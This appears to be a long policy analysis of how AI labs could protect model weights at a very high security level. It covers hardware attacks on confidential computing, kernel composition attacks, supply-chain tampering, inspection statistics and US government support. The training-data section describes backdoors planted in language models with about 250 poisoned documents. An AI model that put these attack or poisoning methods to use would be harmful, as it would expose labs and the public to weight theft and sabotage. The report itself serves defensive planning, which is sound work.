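In 2025, academic teams published several physical attacks on confidential computing. Battering RAM needed about $50 of equipment, and WireTap and TEE.fail each needed less than $1,000. All three required physical access to a server. Together they defeated protections in Intel and AMD processors, including the features that NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs depend on. Intel and AMD responded that they do not claim their products stop physical attacks like these.

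The attacks broke the guarantee that nobody with access to the machine can read the protected data. Some also broke attestation, which is worse, by extracting the secret keys that processors use to prove they are genuine. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one, and a key server that relies on attestation will send it the key that decrypts the weights. TEE.fail showed that stolen attestation keys also undermine confidential computing on NVIDIA's GPUs.

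An attacker can get an attestation key without entering the datacenter by buying a server of the same model and extracting a key from it. A lab should therefore keep a list of the individual chips it owns and accept attestation only from those, so that a key from someone else's server is useless.

The remaining attacks require someone inside the Red Zone. The guards, mantraps and two-person rule of an SL5 site make these attacks much harder than in a rented datacenter. A lab could therefore reasonably use today's chips, as long as it doesn't rely on them to withstand a physical attack or to protect the weights if raiders take the building. It would also depend more on the vetting of technicians.

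### Approved programs in a harmful order

Signing every program isn't enough to stop a compromised host from stealing the weights. Accelerators run many small programs called kernels, each of which does one job, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. The host decides which kernel runs next and on which data. For example, one approved kernel might copy data from one part of memory to another, and a second might send out whatever is in the area reserved for answers. Both are harmless in normal use, but a compromised host could use the first to copy the weights into that area and the second to send them out as if they were answers.

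Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current products have no mechanism to prevent it. Nobody can check every possible order in advance, because even 50 approved kernels can be run ten in a row in nearly 100 quadrillion ways (50¹⁰), before counting the choice of data. The cap on outbound traffic would still slow the theft, but the accelerator itself wouldn't stop it.

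One of the two possible solutions mentioned in the SL5 draft is Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024. The owner doesn't have to trust the CPU, because the accelerator controls its own memory isolation. The accelerator's firmware also checks that operations run in an approved order, so the host can't rearrange them. This comes close to what SL5 requires, but a lab can't just buy it. Huawei, a Chinese company, makes Ascend chips, so an American lab would need its own supplier to build something similar.

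The other solution is to combine many kernels into a few large ones, called fused kernels. A single fused kernel might do everything from reading a question to producing the next token, with no opportunity for the host to intervene. The lab then verifies that none of these kernels leaks data, alone or in combination, which becomes realistic when there are three kernels instead of 50.

Fused kernels can solve the ordering problem, but they don't help if the attacker can load their own program. Something still has to stop the host from running any other kernel, and on Blackwell that again depends on the protected CPU. Thiergart and colleagues therefore seem too optimistic in saying that fused kernels, although they complicate the software, avoid the need to involve the chip maker.

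They also suit some work better than others. A lab that runs a finished model can use the same few kernels for months, but research constantly needs new ones. Verifying each new kernel would add to the wait for testing and signing. The SL5 draft lists as an open question whether either approach is feasible for research. The most realistic near-term use is therefore an enclave that only answers researchers' questions.

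### A sealed module for the weights

The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* calls its sealed, run-only device a secure weight module. It resembles the hardware security modules in which banks keep their encryption keys. A bank's computers can send such a module a payment to sign, but no command makes it reveal the key. A secure weight module would similarly run the model to answer questions without releasing the weights.

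The agenda argues that even the best confidential computing today depends on dozens of components, and that a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. The proposed module would have no operating system, drivers or general-purpose instructions. Its memory would have one compartment for the weights, which the owner can write only once, and another for questions, intermediate results and answers. Fixed circuits connecting the two would prevent weights from reaching the second compartment, and a separate monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything unexpected. Because the device is so limited, engineers might be able to prove some of its security properties mathematically, which is hardly possible for a modern GPU.

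Write-once memory rules out training, which changes the weights at every step. The module also can't stop a rival from training a copy on the model's answers. Cryptographers spent decades making sure a bank's module reveals nothing about the key through its output, but according to the agenda, nobody has done the equivalent work for AI models.

The agenda suggests keeping performance loss below 10% and puts the complete module several years from production. Developing tamper resistance against states would by itself take 18 months to four years. If that work began when the agenda came out, it would finish between early 2028 and mid-2030, so the module will probably come too late for the first SL5 datacenters.

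A lab in a hurry could instead put a sealed enclosure around existing accelerators. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses secure enclosures and the trade-off between security and speed of deployment. An enclosure may be the only major protection a lab can add to a finished chip, but it makes repairs harder. NVIDIA designs its Vera Rubin racks so that technicians can swap parts while the rest of the rack keeps working, whereas a tamper-resistant case should erase its keys when anyone opens it. A lab making 25 GPU repairs a day would have to replace a whole sealed unit and reload the keys each time.

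### Requirements have to arrive years early

Chip designers finish their work at tapeout, when they send the final layout to the factory. To add a circuit after that, they have to change the layout, pay for new production masks and wait months for new chips. A firmware update can change how a chip uses the circuits it has, and may fix a mistake in the attestation process, but it can't add an encryption engine to a link or a tamper sensor beside the memory.

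A new accelerator typically takes around three years from the first architectural decisions to large-scale production. A lab that wants suitable chips in early 2029 would have had to give the chip maker its requirements in early 2026, about when the SL5 draft came out. NVIDIA's public roadmap puts Feynman, the architecture after Rubin, in 2028, so the company has probably settled much of that design already. The SL5 draft lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

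For this reason, Thiergart and colleagues want labs to approach chip makers during the architecture phase and write the security features into their purchase contracts. Labs can do this now, even if they haven't decided to build an SL5 datacenter. If they ask too late, they will have to wait for another generation of chips, whereas asking now means paying for some unused circuits if they later decide against SL5.

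### How much influence a buyer has

Chip makers have good commercial reasons to provide some of these features. Banks, hospitals and government agencies want to use AI in the cloud without letting the cloud company see their data, and *AI Security Priorities* reports that confidential computing is becoming a competitive advantage. This demand explains why NVIDIA has improved attestation and encryption with each generation. NVIDIA has much less reason to defend against a state that takes a chip apart, because few customers expect such an attack and the rest would have to pay for the defense too.

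A single AI lab has limited influence over chip makers, even if it spends billions. As long as demand for accelerators exceeds supply, a lab that refuses chips without tamper protection will mostly leave more of them for its competitors. A large prepaid order could persuade a maker to add the protection, especially if the lab also pays for the design work.

Labs would have more influence over a chip maker if several of them put the same security requirements in their contracts. The maker could spread the cost over many more chips, and no lab would lose its place in the queue for chips by asking. The SL5 Task Force is a natural place to agree on these requirements, since its executive group includes both labs and chip providers. The labs already have some common ground. According to *AI Security Priorities*, OpenAI has called for extending trusted computing to AI accelerators, Anthropic has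 co-published a paper on confidential systems for running models, and Google DeepMind's safety framework specifies confidential computing for its highest-risk models.

### Labs that design their own chips

A lab that designs its own accelerator can decide what goes into the chip. Google is in the best position because it both designs the TPUs and trains the Gemini models. OpenAI is developing a chip with Broadcom and planned to start using custom chips in 2026. If it kept to that schedule, it almost certainly fixed the first version's design before the SL5 draft appeared, so any missing features would have to wait for a later version.

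Such a lab can use an open-source design for its root of trust, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, instead of starting from scratch. Outside experts can inspect these designs. Memory isolation, encrypted links and tamper protection are harder to add because they have to fit the rest of the chip. A team building its first accelerator will also be under pressure to make it fast, and may put off security features.

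The biggest gain may be control over firmware. The SL5 draft requires accelerators to accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. This stops most attackers, but anyone who steals the signing key, or a government that forces the manufacturer to use it, could produce hostile firmware that every chip accepts. In 2022 the hacker group Lapsus$ stole certificates that NVIDIA used for signing Windows software, and criminals then used them to make malware look genuine. Those certificates weren't for signing GPU firmware, but the theft shows that a chip maker's signing keys can be stolen. A lab with its own chip can keep the firmware key under its two-person rule. Other labs could ask their supplier for chips that also require the customer's signature on firmware.

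A lab that designs its own chips still depends on outside manufacturers. Hardly any company that designs advanced AI chips also makes them, and most rely on TSMC in Taiwan for production and on a handful of firms for memory. Other companies package the chips, test them and build them into servers. Someone at any of these stages can add an extra circuit to a chip, even if the lab's design is flawless.

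## The supply chain: checking what is delivered

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, says that hundreds of organizations in several countries may contribute to a single electronic product. An AI lab has contracts with only a few of them, and any of the others could employ someone who works for a foreign state.

### From the layout to the rack

| Step | Who could tamper | Who could notice |
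|---|---|---|
| Chip design | The maker's engineers, or suppliers of ready-made circuit blocks and design software | Colleagues who review and simulate the design |
| Foundry (makes the silicon) | Staff who prepare the masks or run the machines | The chip maker, by comparing finished chips with the layout |
| Packaging and testing | Staff who join the processor to its memory or load its secret keys | The chip maker, with X-rays and electrical tests |
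| Board and server assembly | Factory workers, and suppliers of small parts and firmware | The server maker or the lab, by comparing boards with a reference |
| Shipping | Couriers, warehouse staff and customs officers | The lab, if it checks the seals and the contents |
| Installation and repair | Technicians | Their escorts |
| Power and cooling equipment | Manufacturers and maintenance firms | The datacenter's engineers, if they examine the controllers |

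The foundry prints the layout onto silicon using masks, patterned plates that work a bit like photographic negatives. An extra circuit in a mask appears in every chip printed with it, so one spy at the foundry could compromise a whole cluster, while a courier can alter only the boxes he handles. The courier's changes are easier to see, because he'll probably add a part to a board or swap a module. A chip altered at the foundry may differ from a good one by a few transistors among billions.

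An accelerator gets its secret identity key during production, and anyone who copies the key there can later impersonate the chip. Inspecting the chip won't reveal the theft, because copying the key leaves the hardware unchanged. In 2015 the news site The Intercept published documents in which British and American spies claimed to have stolen huge numbers of keys from Gemalto, a maker of SIM cards. Gemalto accepted that the agencies had probably broken into its office networks, but disputed the scale of the theft.

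A server's main board also carries a management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart and repair the machine remotely. It's a good place to hide malicious code because it runs even when the server is off and few buyers inspect its software closely.

IAPS warns that attackers may tamper with cables, cooling or power systems before installation. It considers Chinese-made hardware especially risky but doesn't assume that products from elsewhere are safe. A saboteur could use a pump controller to stop the coolant, and a hall producing 100 megawatts of heat would then have to shut down almost at once. The same controller would be of little use to a thief because it never holds model weights.

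The evidence of such sabotage is weak. In 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters and batteries, but nobody has publicly shown that the devices had a hostile purpose. According to the Wall Street Journal, US officials in 2019 diverted a Chinese transformer bound for Colorado to Sandia National Laboratories, and the government has not published what it found.

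IAPS wants governments to map which datacenter components come from China and move that production to more trusted places. A lab can map the components in its own building, but it can't create a new industry to manufacture electrical transformers.

### Documented cases of altered hardware

In 1984 the NSA took about 11 tons of equipment out of the American embassy in Moscow and X-rayed it. Analysts eventually found Soviet bugs in 16 IBM electric typewriters from the embassy and the Leningrad consulate. The bugs recorded keystrokes and sent them out by radio. The Soviets had installed the first about eight years earlier, probably while the typewriters were in transit. Earlier security sweeps had missed the bugs, partly because the Soviets could switch them off when inspectors came.

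American spies have done much the same. An NSA document from 2010, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, describes how staff intercepted routers and servers on their way to foreign targets, installed implants, resealed the boxes and sent them on. A photograph shows them opening a Cisco carton. Cisco later began shipping equipment for some sensitive customers to unrelated addresses, so that spies wouldn't know which boxes to open.

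In 2024 Israeli agents controlled the company supplying pagers to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, so they didn't need to intercept anything. Hezbollah bought about 5,000 Taiwanese-branded pagers with explosives hidden in the batteries. Reuters reported that Hezbollah had put pagers through airport security scanners and found nothing suspicious. The explosions killed at least 12 people and injured thousands.

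The best-known report of tampering with servers like those used for AI is doubtful. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had got subcontractors of the server maker Supermicro to add a tiny spy chip to its boards, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon all denied it, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt them. An outside firm hired by Supermicro found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published more in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced an altered board. Researchers have since built similar implants, which shows that such an attack is possible but not whether this one happened.

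No state has been publicly confirmed to have added a hidden circuit to a chip at a foundry. But University of Michigan researchers showed in 2016 that a factory could add one small enough to escape ordinary tests, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Still, a lab with limited time should probably check shipping and lesser-known suppliers first, because states have compromised equipment through them before.

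### Contracts, lists and second suppliers

For most hardware measures, Thiergart and colleagues refer labs to NIST SP 800-161, *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022), a general guide for US agencies and their suppliers. It sets out dozens of sensible precautions, but NIST's remit is ordinary federal systems, not those that handle national security secrets. That makes the guide a surprisingly undemanding basis for SL5, and the supply chain may be the part of the draft that most needs more work.

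A lab begins with an inventory of its suppliers, recording what each one provides, which system uses it and how critical that system is. The guide's minimum covers only direct suppliers. For an AI lab, that might include the company that assembles the servers but not the foundry, which is two steps further back, or the maker of a voltage regulator, which is further still.

To reach those companies, the lab writes its security terms into the main contract and obliges the supplier to pass them down to subcontractors. The terms might require screening of developers, inspection of parts and prompt notice of any break-in. Boyens and colleagues also tell buyers to research fourth- and fifth-party suppliers before signing. The contract terms give the lab a right to ask questions, but they won't stop a spy, and they have little force in China, where a 2017 law obliges companies to support the state's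 intelligence work.

A qualified bidders list names the firms that may compete for an order, and a qualified manufacturers list names approved makers. The US military's *Provisions Governing Qualification* explains that approval for a manufacturers list covers a maker's materials and processes instead of each product, which suits technology that changes quickly. A lab could therefore keep the same list through several generations of accelerators.

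Such lists are good at keeping out counterfeits. In 2024 an American court sentenced Onur Aksoy to six and a half years in prison for selling fake Cisco equipment from China, some of which ended up in US military systems. Buyers would have avoided the fakes by buying only from Cisco or its authorized dealers. Lists offer much less protection against a state with an agent inside an approved factory. Yet Boyens and colleagues let a buyer accept commercial products without verification if the organization authorizes it, for example through an approved products list. A lab aiming for SL5 should drop that exemption, at least for anything in a Red Zone.

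The SL5 draft also asks for several suppliers of critical parts where the market allows it. This protects against shortages, but its effect on spying depends on how the parts are arranged. Suppose a spy has an independent 5% chance of compromising each maker. If two encryptors from different makers are placed in series, the spy has to compromise both makers, and the chance falls to 0.25%. If accelerators from two makers run side by side and each holds the weights, compromising either maker is enough, and the chance rises to nearly 10%. A second source of accelerators therefore makes the weights easier to steal, even though it helps keep the cluster running.

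Boyens and colleagues also suggest making deliveries hard to predict. A buyer can switch carriers and routes at random, vary resupply times, or send critical parts to a trusted depot so that nobody along the way knows who will use them. A lab can conceal its identity when it buys a dozen encryptors, though it can't hide an order for 100,000 accelerators. The same approach helps with spares. A cluster that replaces 25 GPUs a day needs about 9,000 spares a year, and a spy who missed the original delivery could wait for those. The lab could buy a year's supply with the first order, inspect it and lock it up.

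### Ten altered units among 100,000

Suppose a spy alters 10 of the 100,000 accelerators in a cluster. The lab picks 1,000 at random and inspects them perfectly. Each altered unit has a 99% chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

For a 95% chance, the lab would have to inspect about 26,000. The result depends heavily on how many units the spy alters.

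| Altered units | Chance that 1,000 perfect inspections find at least one | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95,000 |
| 10 | 10% | 26,000 |
| 100 | 63% | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 300 |

Real inspections miss things. If an inspection catches an altered unit with probability d, and the lab inspects n of N units of which K are altered, the chance of at least one find is approximately

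P = 1 − (1 − d × n / N)ᴷ.

If 10 units in the cluster have been altered and an inspection detects an altered unit half the time, inspecting 1,000 units gives the lab about a 5% chance of finding at least one of the 10. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 52,000 inspections. If the inspection method detects fewer than about 26% of the altered units it is used on, the chance stays below 95% even when the lab inspects the entire cluster.

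False alarms add to the work. A method that wrongly flags one good unit in a thousand would produce about 26 false alarms in 26,000 inspections, alongside two or three real finds at best.

The formula also assumes that each altered unit has an independent chance of escaping notice, which is often wrong. If Hezbollah's scanners couldn't see the explosive in one pager, they presumably couldn't see it in the next, and scanning thousands more wouldn't have revealed it. A lab therefore gains more from combining different methods than from repeating one. Thiergart and colleagues mention radiography, which can show an extra part under a chip; material analysis, which can reveal solder or plastic that the maker doesn't use; and electrical testing, which can pick up an unusual power draw. Boyens and colleagues want inspections before first use and periodically afterward.

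The draft's acceptance tests on accelerators can't replace these inspections, because a spy's addition could leave every security feature working.

Random sampling is a poor defense against tampering in transit because a spy may need to alter only one server, so the lab should inspect them all. With eight GPUs per server, the cluster has 12,500 servers. If each takes two hours to open, X-ray and compare with a reference, inspecting them all would take 25,000 hours, or about 13 people working full-time for a year. That's affordable for a cluster worth billions of dollars, though metal cooling plates obscure the X-ray image and inspectors may have to remove some of them. The reference should come from the maker's design files, because if a spy altered every server in the same way, comparing one with another would show no difference.

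To detect tampering at the foundry, inspectors have to grind the chip away layer by layer, photograph each layer under an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the layout. This destroys the GPU, and destroying 26,000 of them at an assumed $30,000 each would cost $780 million. But an altered mask affects every chip in a production batch, so inspectors can sample one GPU from each batch instead. A batch of 25 wafers yields very roughly 1,500 large chips, so 100,000 GPUs with two such chips each come from about 130 batches. Destroying 130 GPUs would cost around $4 million.

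In 2023, researchers from Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Society tried this comparison on four chips and found 37 of 40 planted differences. The three they missed were all on the most modern chip, a 28-nanometer design. Today's accelerators have far smaller features, and an inspector would need the layout, which chip makers guard closely. So the chip maker would have to inspect the chips itself or let an independent laboratory do it under strict secrecy.

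A method that finds alterations without destroying the chip would be very useful. The US Department of Commerce has signed a letter of intent to give OBSIDIA Semiconductors up to $34 million to develop one that detects counterfeit and malicious components. The award isn't final, but the plan to fund its development suggests that nobody sells an adequate tool yet.

### Custom parts and the Trusted Foundry

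If a lab can't trust a component and can't check it well enough, the remaining option in the SL5 draft is to build a replacement. This is realistic for small things, such as the firmware of a management controller or the device that caps outbound data, but not for a whole accelerator unless the lab already designs its own. For custom software, Boyens and colleagues advise keeping the source code, build scripts and tests so that someone else can maintain it later.

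Custom hardware still needs a factory, and the US government runs the Trusted Foundry program for this purpose. DMEA (2023), the Pentagon's microelectronics agency, says it set up the program with the NSA in 2003. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, defines trust as confidence based on assessing the people and processes behind a component. According to Trenton Systems, a computer maker, DMEA accredits services across the whole chain, including design, masks, foundry work, packaging and testing.

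The government's orders are typically low in volume, according to the Department of War, and a commercial factory has little reason to give them priority or special handling. The government therefore uses the program to pay for guaranteed access. The Department of War reports that GlobalFoundries, the main supplier, has a $3.13 billion contract with a ten-year ordering period.

The government negotiates these contracts for its own users, so a lab without government work can't simply place an order. GovConWire describes a newer purchasing scheme, worth up to $500 million, that is also meant for the Department of War and defense contractors. A lab with a defense contract could presumably use the program for parts its contract covers, but probably not for its commercial datacenter.

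DMEA notes that GlobalFoundries offers the same technologies through commercial and trusted "flows", which are separate procedures for handling an order. Without permission to use the trusted flow, a lab could still order a data limiter through the commercial one and inspect the result. The lab would not get the accredited handling, but inspection may be good enough for such a simple chip.

The program can't supply leading-edge accelerators through GlobalFoundries. The government accredited the company's factory in Malta, New York, for chips down to 12 nanometers, according to Electronics360's *GlobalFoundries becomes DoD trusted supplier* (2023). NVIDIA's last major AI chip at 12 nanometers was the V100, from 2017. Its advertised speed is about 125 trillion operations per second, compared with about 2,250 trillion for a Blackwell B200 at the same precision. A lab would need about 18 V100s,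 and far more electricity, to match one B200.

Intel is the more promising candidate. RAMP-C, a Pentagon program that ended in July 2026, helped companies design prototypes for Intel's most advanced process, 18A. NVIDIA was among the companies it paid to run test chips, according to James (2026), in *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot that paid Nvidia and others*. A later program, Secure Enclave, is meant to produce advanced chips for military needs (Albon, 2024, *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply*). ExecutiveBiz's *Intel Foundry Wraps Up RAMP-C, Turns to Secure Enclave for Defense Chips* reports that Secure Enclave is meant to carry RAMP-C's work into production volumes for the government.

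Going from a test chip to an accelerator would take much more work, though. Intel signed its first outside customer for 18A only in November 2026, and didn't name it (Rojas, 2026, *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*). Mint's *Intel lands first 18A chip customer, takes on TSMC* quotes an analyst who considers NVIDIA a possible customer. It also reports that Intel can't meet existing demand. Moving an accelerator from TSMC to Intel would also mean redoing much of the physical design, so a trusted American version in time for 2028 or 2029 looks very unlikely. Even if one were ready, the memory stacked beside the processor would probably come from somewhere else.

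The rule that Trenton Systems quotes requires accredited suppliers for chips designed or tailored for military use. It does not cover off-the-shelf accelerators, so a defense agency that buys them depends on TSMC just as a private lab does.

### Training data from outside

Thiergart and colleagues treat outside data as part of the supply chain, since a poisoned document can carry an attack into a model much as an altered part can carry one into a server. Automated detectors check everything a model might take in, including images, audio and code, while it is in the staging area. People then review at least a sample of what the detectors flag or can't classify.

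A document that evades the detectors never reaches a human reviewer. Thiergart and colleagues admit that reliable detection is an unsolved research problem and that today's best defenses aren't enough against sophisticated attackers.

Attackers may need to poison very few training documents. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion weights, and that larger models trained on more data didn't need more poisoned documents. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, so one more useful to an attacker may be harder to plant. Checking a random sample of the training data would hardly help. If the training set has a billion documents and people read a million of them at random, they have a 22% chance of seeing even one of the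 250, and they would still have to recognize it.

The SL5 draft has labs record which version of a detector checked which data, so that they can scan the data again when detectors improve. If a new scan finds poison in data that a model was trained on, the lab may have to retrain the model.

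## What only state agencies can provide

An intelligence agency might know which of a lab's suppliers a foreign spy service has already compromised, which the lab can't learn by X-raying every server it buys. Agencies can also legally do things that would be crimes for a company's staff, such as breaking into a foreign network. Security clearances and NSA-certified encryptors clearly have to come from the government. It's less clear whether a lab needs the state for warnings, counterintelligence, test attacks, armed defense and accreditation, because private firms offer a partial substitute for each.

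### Warnings from secret sources

Security companies sell warnings too, and some are excellent. In December 2020 the American firm FireEye discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, a maker of network software. The same hackers had spent months inside several US government departments without anyone there noticing. The US government later identified them as Russia's foreign intelligence service.

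FireEye found the code because the hackers had also broken into FireEye. Companies mostly learn of an attack once it reaches their own computers or a customer's, but an intelligence agency can learn of it earlier by watching the attackers. According to the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant*, Dutch intelligence officers got into a Russian hacking group's network in 2014 and used the security camera at the hackers' office to watch people enter. They then warned the Americans about an attack on the State Department. US law forbids companies from breaking into an attacker's computers, even in self-defense, so only a state can lawfully get warnings this way.

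A lab can receive a classified warning only if at least one person there has a clearance, and that person can't tell uncleared colleagues the reason for the warning. An agency can avoid this problem by passing on only an instruction, such as to replace a certain model of pump controller. But if the lab suddenly replaces all its pump controllers, the attacker may work out that somebody is watching. The agency will keep some warnings to itself for this reason, so a lab that has received no warning can't assume it's safe.

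Agencies also publish some of what they know. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that Chinese companies were training models on the answers of American ones (distillation). MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* reports that the agencies named six companies and accused them of extracting billions of tokens since late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about this. They told labs to look for accounts whose usage is out of proportion to their subscriptions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). This advice helps a lab that sells access to its models online, but it does little for a covered model on an SL5 network, which has no outside customers.

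### Investigating a suspected spy

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port. OpenAI says it used its own models to study the device, identified the employee who had planted it and went to the FBI (The Korea Times, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). The suspect was an engineer and a Saudi citizen. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports, citing the criminal complaint, that he returned to the room on October 5 and looked behind the television, and that security staff found a similar recorder the same day in a bag he had left unattended. The FBI arrested him on October 9, and prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations. These are allegations,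 and OpenAI says it has no indication that he took model weights.

OpenAI did much of the detective work itself, but investigators added evidence from outside the company. They linked prompts about building and hiding such a recorder to a chatbot account associated with the engineer's wife. The FBI also says he and his family had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia (Gioino, 2026, *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*). A private company can't get a search warrant for someone's home or stop them from boarding a plane. On its own, OpenAI could have fired the engineer and sued him, but he could have left the country before the case came to court.

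OpenAI also couldn't easily find out whether anyone had sent him. The Korea Times notes that the complaint includes no explanation of what he planned to do with the recordings. FBI agents can search intelligence files, trace payments, and leave a suspect in place for a while to see whom he contacts. The lab, however, may want him out immediately. A sensible lab would agree with the FBI in advance on which systems a suspect loses access to first, and on an excuse that won't alarm him.

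Help from the FBI is the easiest kind of state help for a lab to get, because reporting a crime requires no contract or clearance. But it may not be enough. In July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

### Test attacks with a state's tools

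A lab can hire very good attackers, including former NSA staff, to test its defenses. These testers can buy software flaws that the vendor doesn't know about. Brokers have publicly offered $5 million or more for a way into an iPhone, so a test budget in the tens of millions could cover several attacks of the kind states use.

However, private testers can't use techniques they learned under an oath of secrecy. They also can't lawfully break into a lab's couriers or pump suppliers without their consent. The lab therefore needs the state only for the classified part of the test, which may be the most dangerous part.

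State testers risk exposing their tools when they attack a real datacenter. If the NSA used one of its best tools on a well-monitored one, the lab's logs might capture it, and anyone who later stole the logs would get the tool too. The agency therefore has good reason to use its second-best tools there. It could avoid the risk by attacking a replica inside a government facility and telling the lab only what to repair. The mock datacenters that the SL5 Task Force is prototyping might serve as a starting point.

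Passing the tests would prove less than it seems. Nevo proposes four state test attacks a year. Suppose each has the same independent chance p of succeeding. If the lab stops all n of them, it can rule out, with 95% confidence, only values of p above

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After a year of successful defense, p could still be as high as 53%, and after three years it could be as high as 22%. To lower that limit to 1%, the lab would have to stop about 300 attacks in a row, which would take 75 years at four attacks a year. Test attacks are therefore a poor way to show that no weaknesses are left, though they are good for finding them.

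### Armed defense against another state

Private guards and local police can handle most violence against AI companies. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California alleges that in April 2026 a Texas man threw a Molotov cocktail at a San Francisco residence and tried to set a related business on fire (*Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*). Prosecutors say he wanted to kill the chief executive of a major AI company. A hardened building with armed guards should stop a lone attacker like this.

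American nuclear power plants are a useful guide to where private responsibility ends. Their owners have to employ armed guards, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sends mock attackers to test each plant at least once every three years. But federal rules don't require owners to design their plants to withstand attack by an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign government. Protecting against foreign armies is the military's job, and it would be odd to expect more of an AI lab than of a company that runs a nuclear reactor.

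Congress could give datacenter guards more powers, as it did for guards at nuclear plants with a 2005 law that lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission authorize them to carry machine guns. Drones are a harder problem because federal law treats them as aircraft, so a private datacenter owner who shoots one down commits a crime. Jamming a drone's radio is also illegal. A lab can install sensors to detect drones, but it has to rely on the authorities to stop them.

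Soldiers based elsewhere may arrive too late to prevent sabotage. If the nearest military helicopter is 100 kilometers away, takes off 15 minutes after the alarm and flies at 250 kilometers per hour, it arrives 39 minutes after the alarm. That gives raiders ample time to wreck the cooling plant. Raiders trying to steal the weights would still fail if the accelerators had erased their keys.

A state that raids a datacenter in Texas risks war with the United States, even if no soldiers guard the site. A lab in the US therefore already gets deterrence, the most valuable part of military protection, without asking for it, while a datacenter in a small country with a weak army does not.

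### Accreditation by someone other than the lab

Under the SL5 draft, the lab certifies its own buildings. A private auditor would be a clear improvement, since it could measure the shield, inspect the doors and interview the guards. But a lab that chooses and pays its own auditor may pick a lenient one. Labs could avoid this by paying into a common fund and letting an independent body assign the auditors.

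Even an honest private auditor doesn't have the government's classified threat lists. A lab that wants classified work also needs more than a private certificate, because only a government official can allow classified information to be kept in the building. Labs that don't want such work don't need this permission.

The government can share the work of certifying an SL5 datacenter with private auditors. When US agencies buy cloud services, private assessors usually inspect the provider, and a government official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. An SL5 scheme could work the same way, with a few security-cleared auditors checking the building against a partly secret list of requirements. The government would then have to provide only the list, the clearances and the final decision.

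### The orders of June 2026

President Trump issued two directives on AI security within a week. The first, on June 2, mainly concerns models that are good at hacking. Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". (In the SL5 draft, by contrast, a lab decides for itself which models are "covered".)

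The order affects the security of the weights because each new group of users gives thieves another possible route to them. The order requires protections for this access, including against insiders, but leaves the details to the agencies. The weights stay where they are if government testers query the model through the lab's existing interface, but any copy the lab handed over would need the same protection as the original. The order also creates a clearinghouse for software flaws, which may help labs fix their systems sooner. It sets no security requirements for the labs' datacenters and doesn't authorize mandatory licensing of models.

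The second directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, deals much more directly with protecting labs. Trump gave the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA 120 days, until October 3, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The NSA's AI Security Center is to help carry this out. The partnerships may include:

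- sharing intelligence about threats
- joint red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker
- help with vetting staff
- security research that companies can't do alone
- better physical security and cybersecurity for datacenters
- technical support like that which defense contractors receive

This covers most of what labs lack: warnings, test attacks and checks on custodians of model weights. It doesn't mention troops or accreditation of private buildings. The word "may" would also allow an agency to share a few threat reports, call that a partnership and leave out the rest.

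NSPM-11 also orders a roadmap for giving national security agencies enough computing power. The roadmap, which was due on September 3, a month before the partnerships, should include a test range for AI and new AI facilities "with the appropriate high security requirements". The facilities are for the government's own work, so labs have no right to train their models there. Building them would still help labs indirectly, because contractors would learn how to build secure AI facilities at scale.

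The memorandum also gave officials 120 days to draft baseline security practices for AI and standard methods for testing AI systems, including ways to verify that high-security systems meet their requirements. These documents could eventually help with accreditation. They are for national security agencies, but a private auditor could use any parts the government publishes.

A lab should be careful about relying on any of this. The White House memorandum is subject to available funding and gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government. If an agency promises to vet 50 custodians by spring and doesn't, the lab can't use the memorandum to force it to.

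### What followed by December

In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the administration was working with companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticized its AI strategy as "ad-hoc". The same month, an NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models. The NSA had a key role in the voluntary testing program, but the official didn't say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*.

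The September warning about distillation is the clearest public example of the help that NSPM-11 describes, since the memorandum names distillation as a threat. The warning came out five days after the roadmap was due and almost a month before the deadline for the partnerships.

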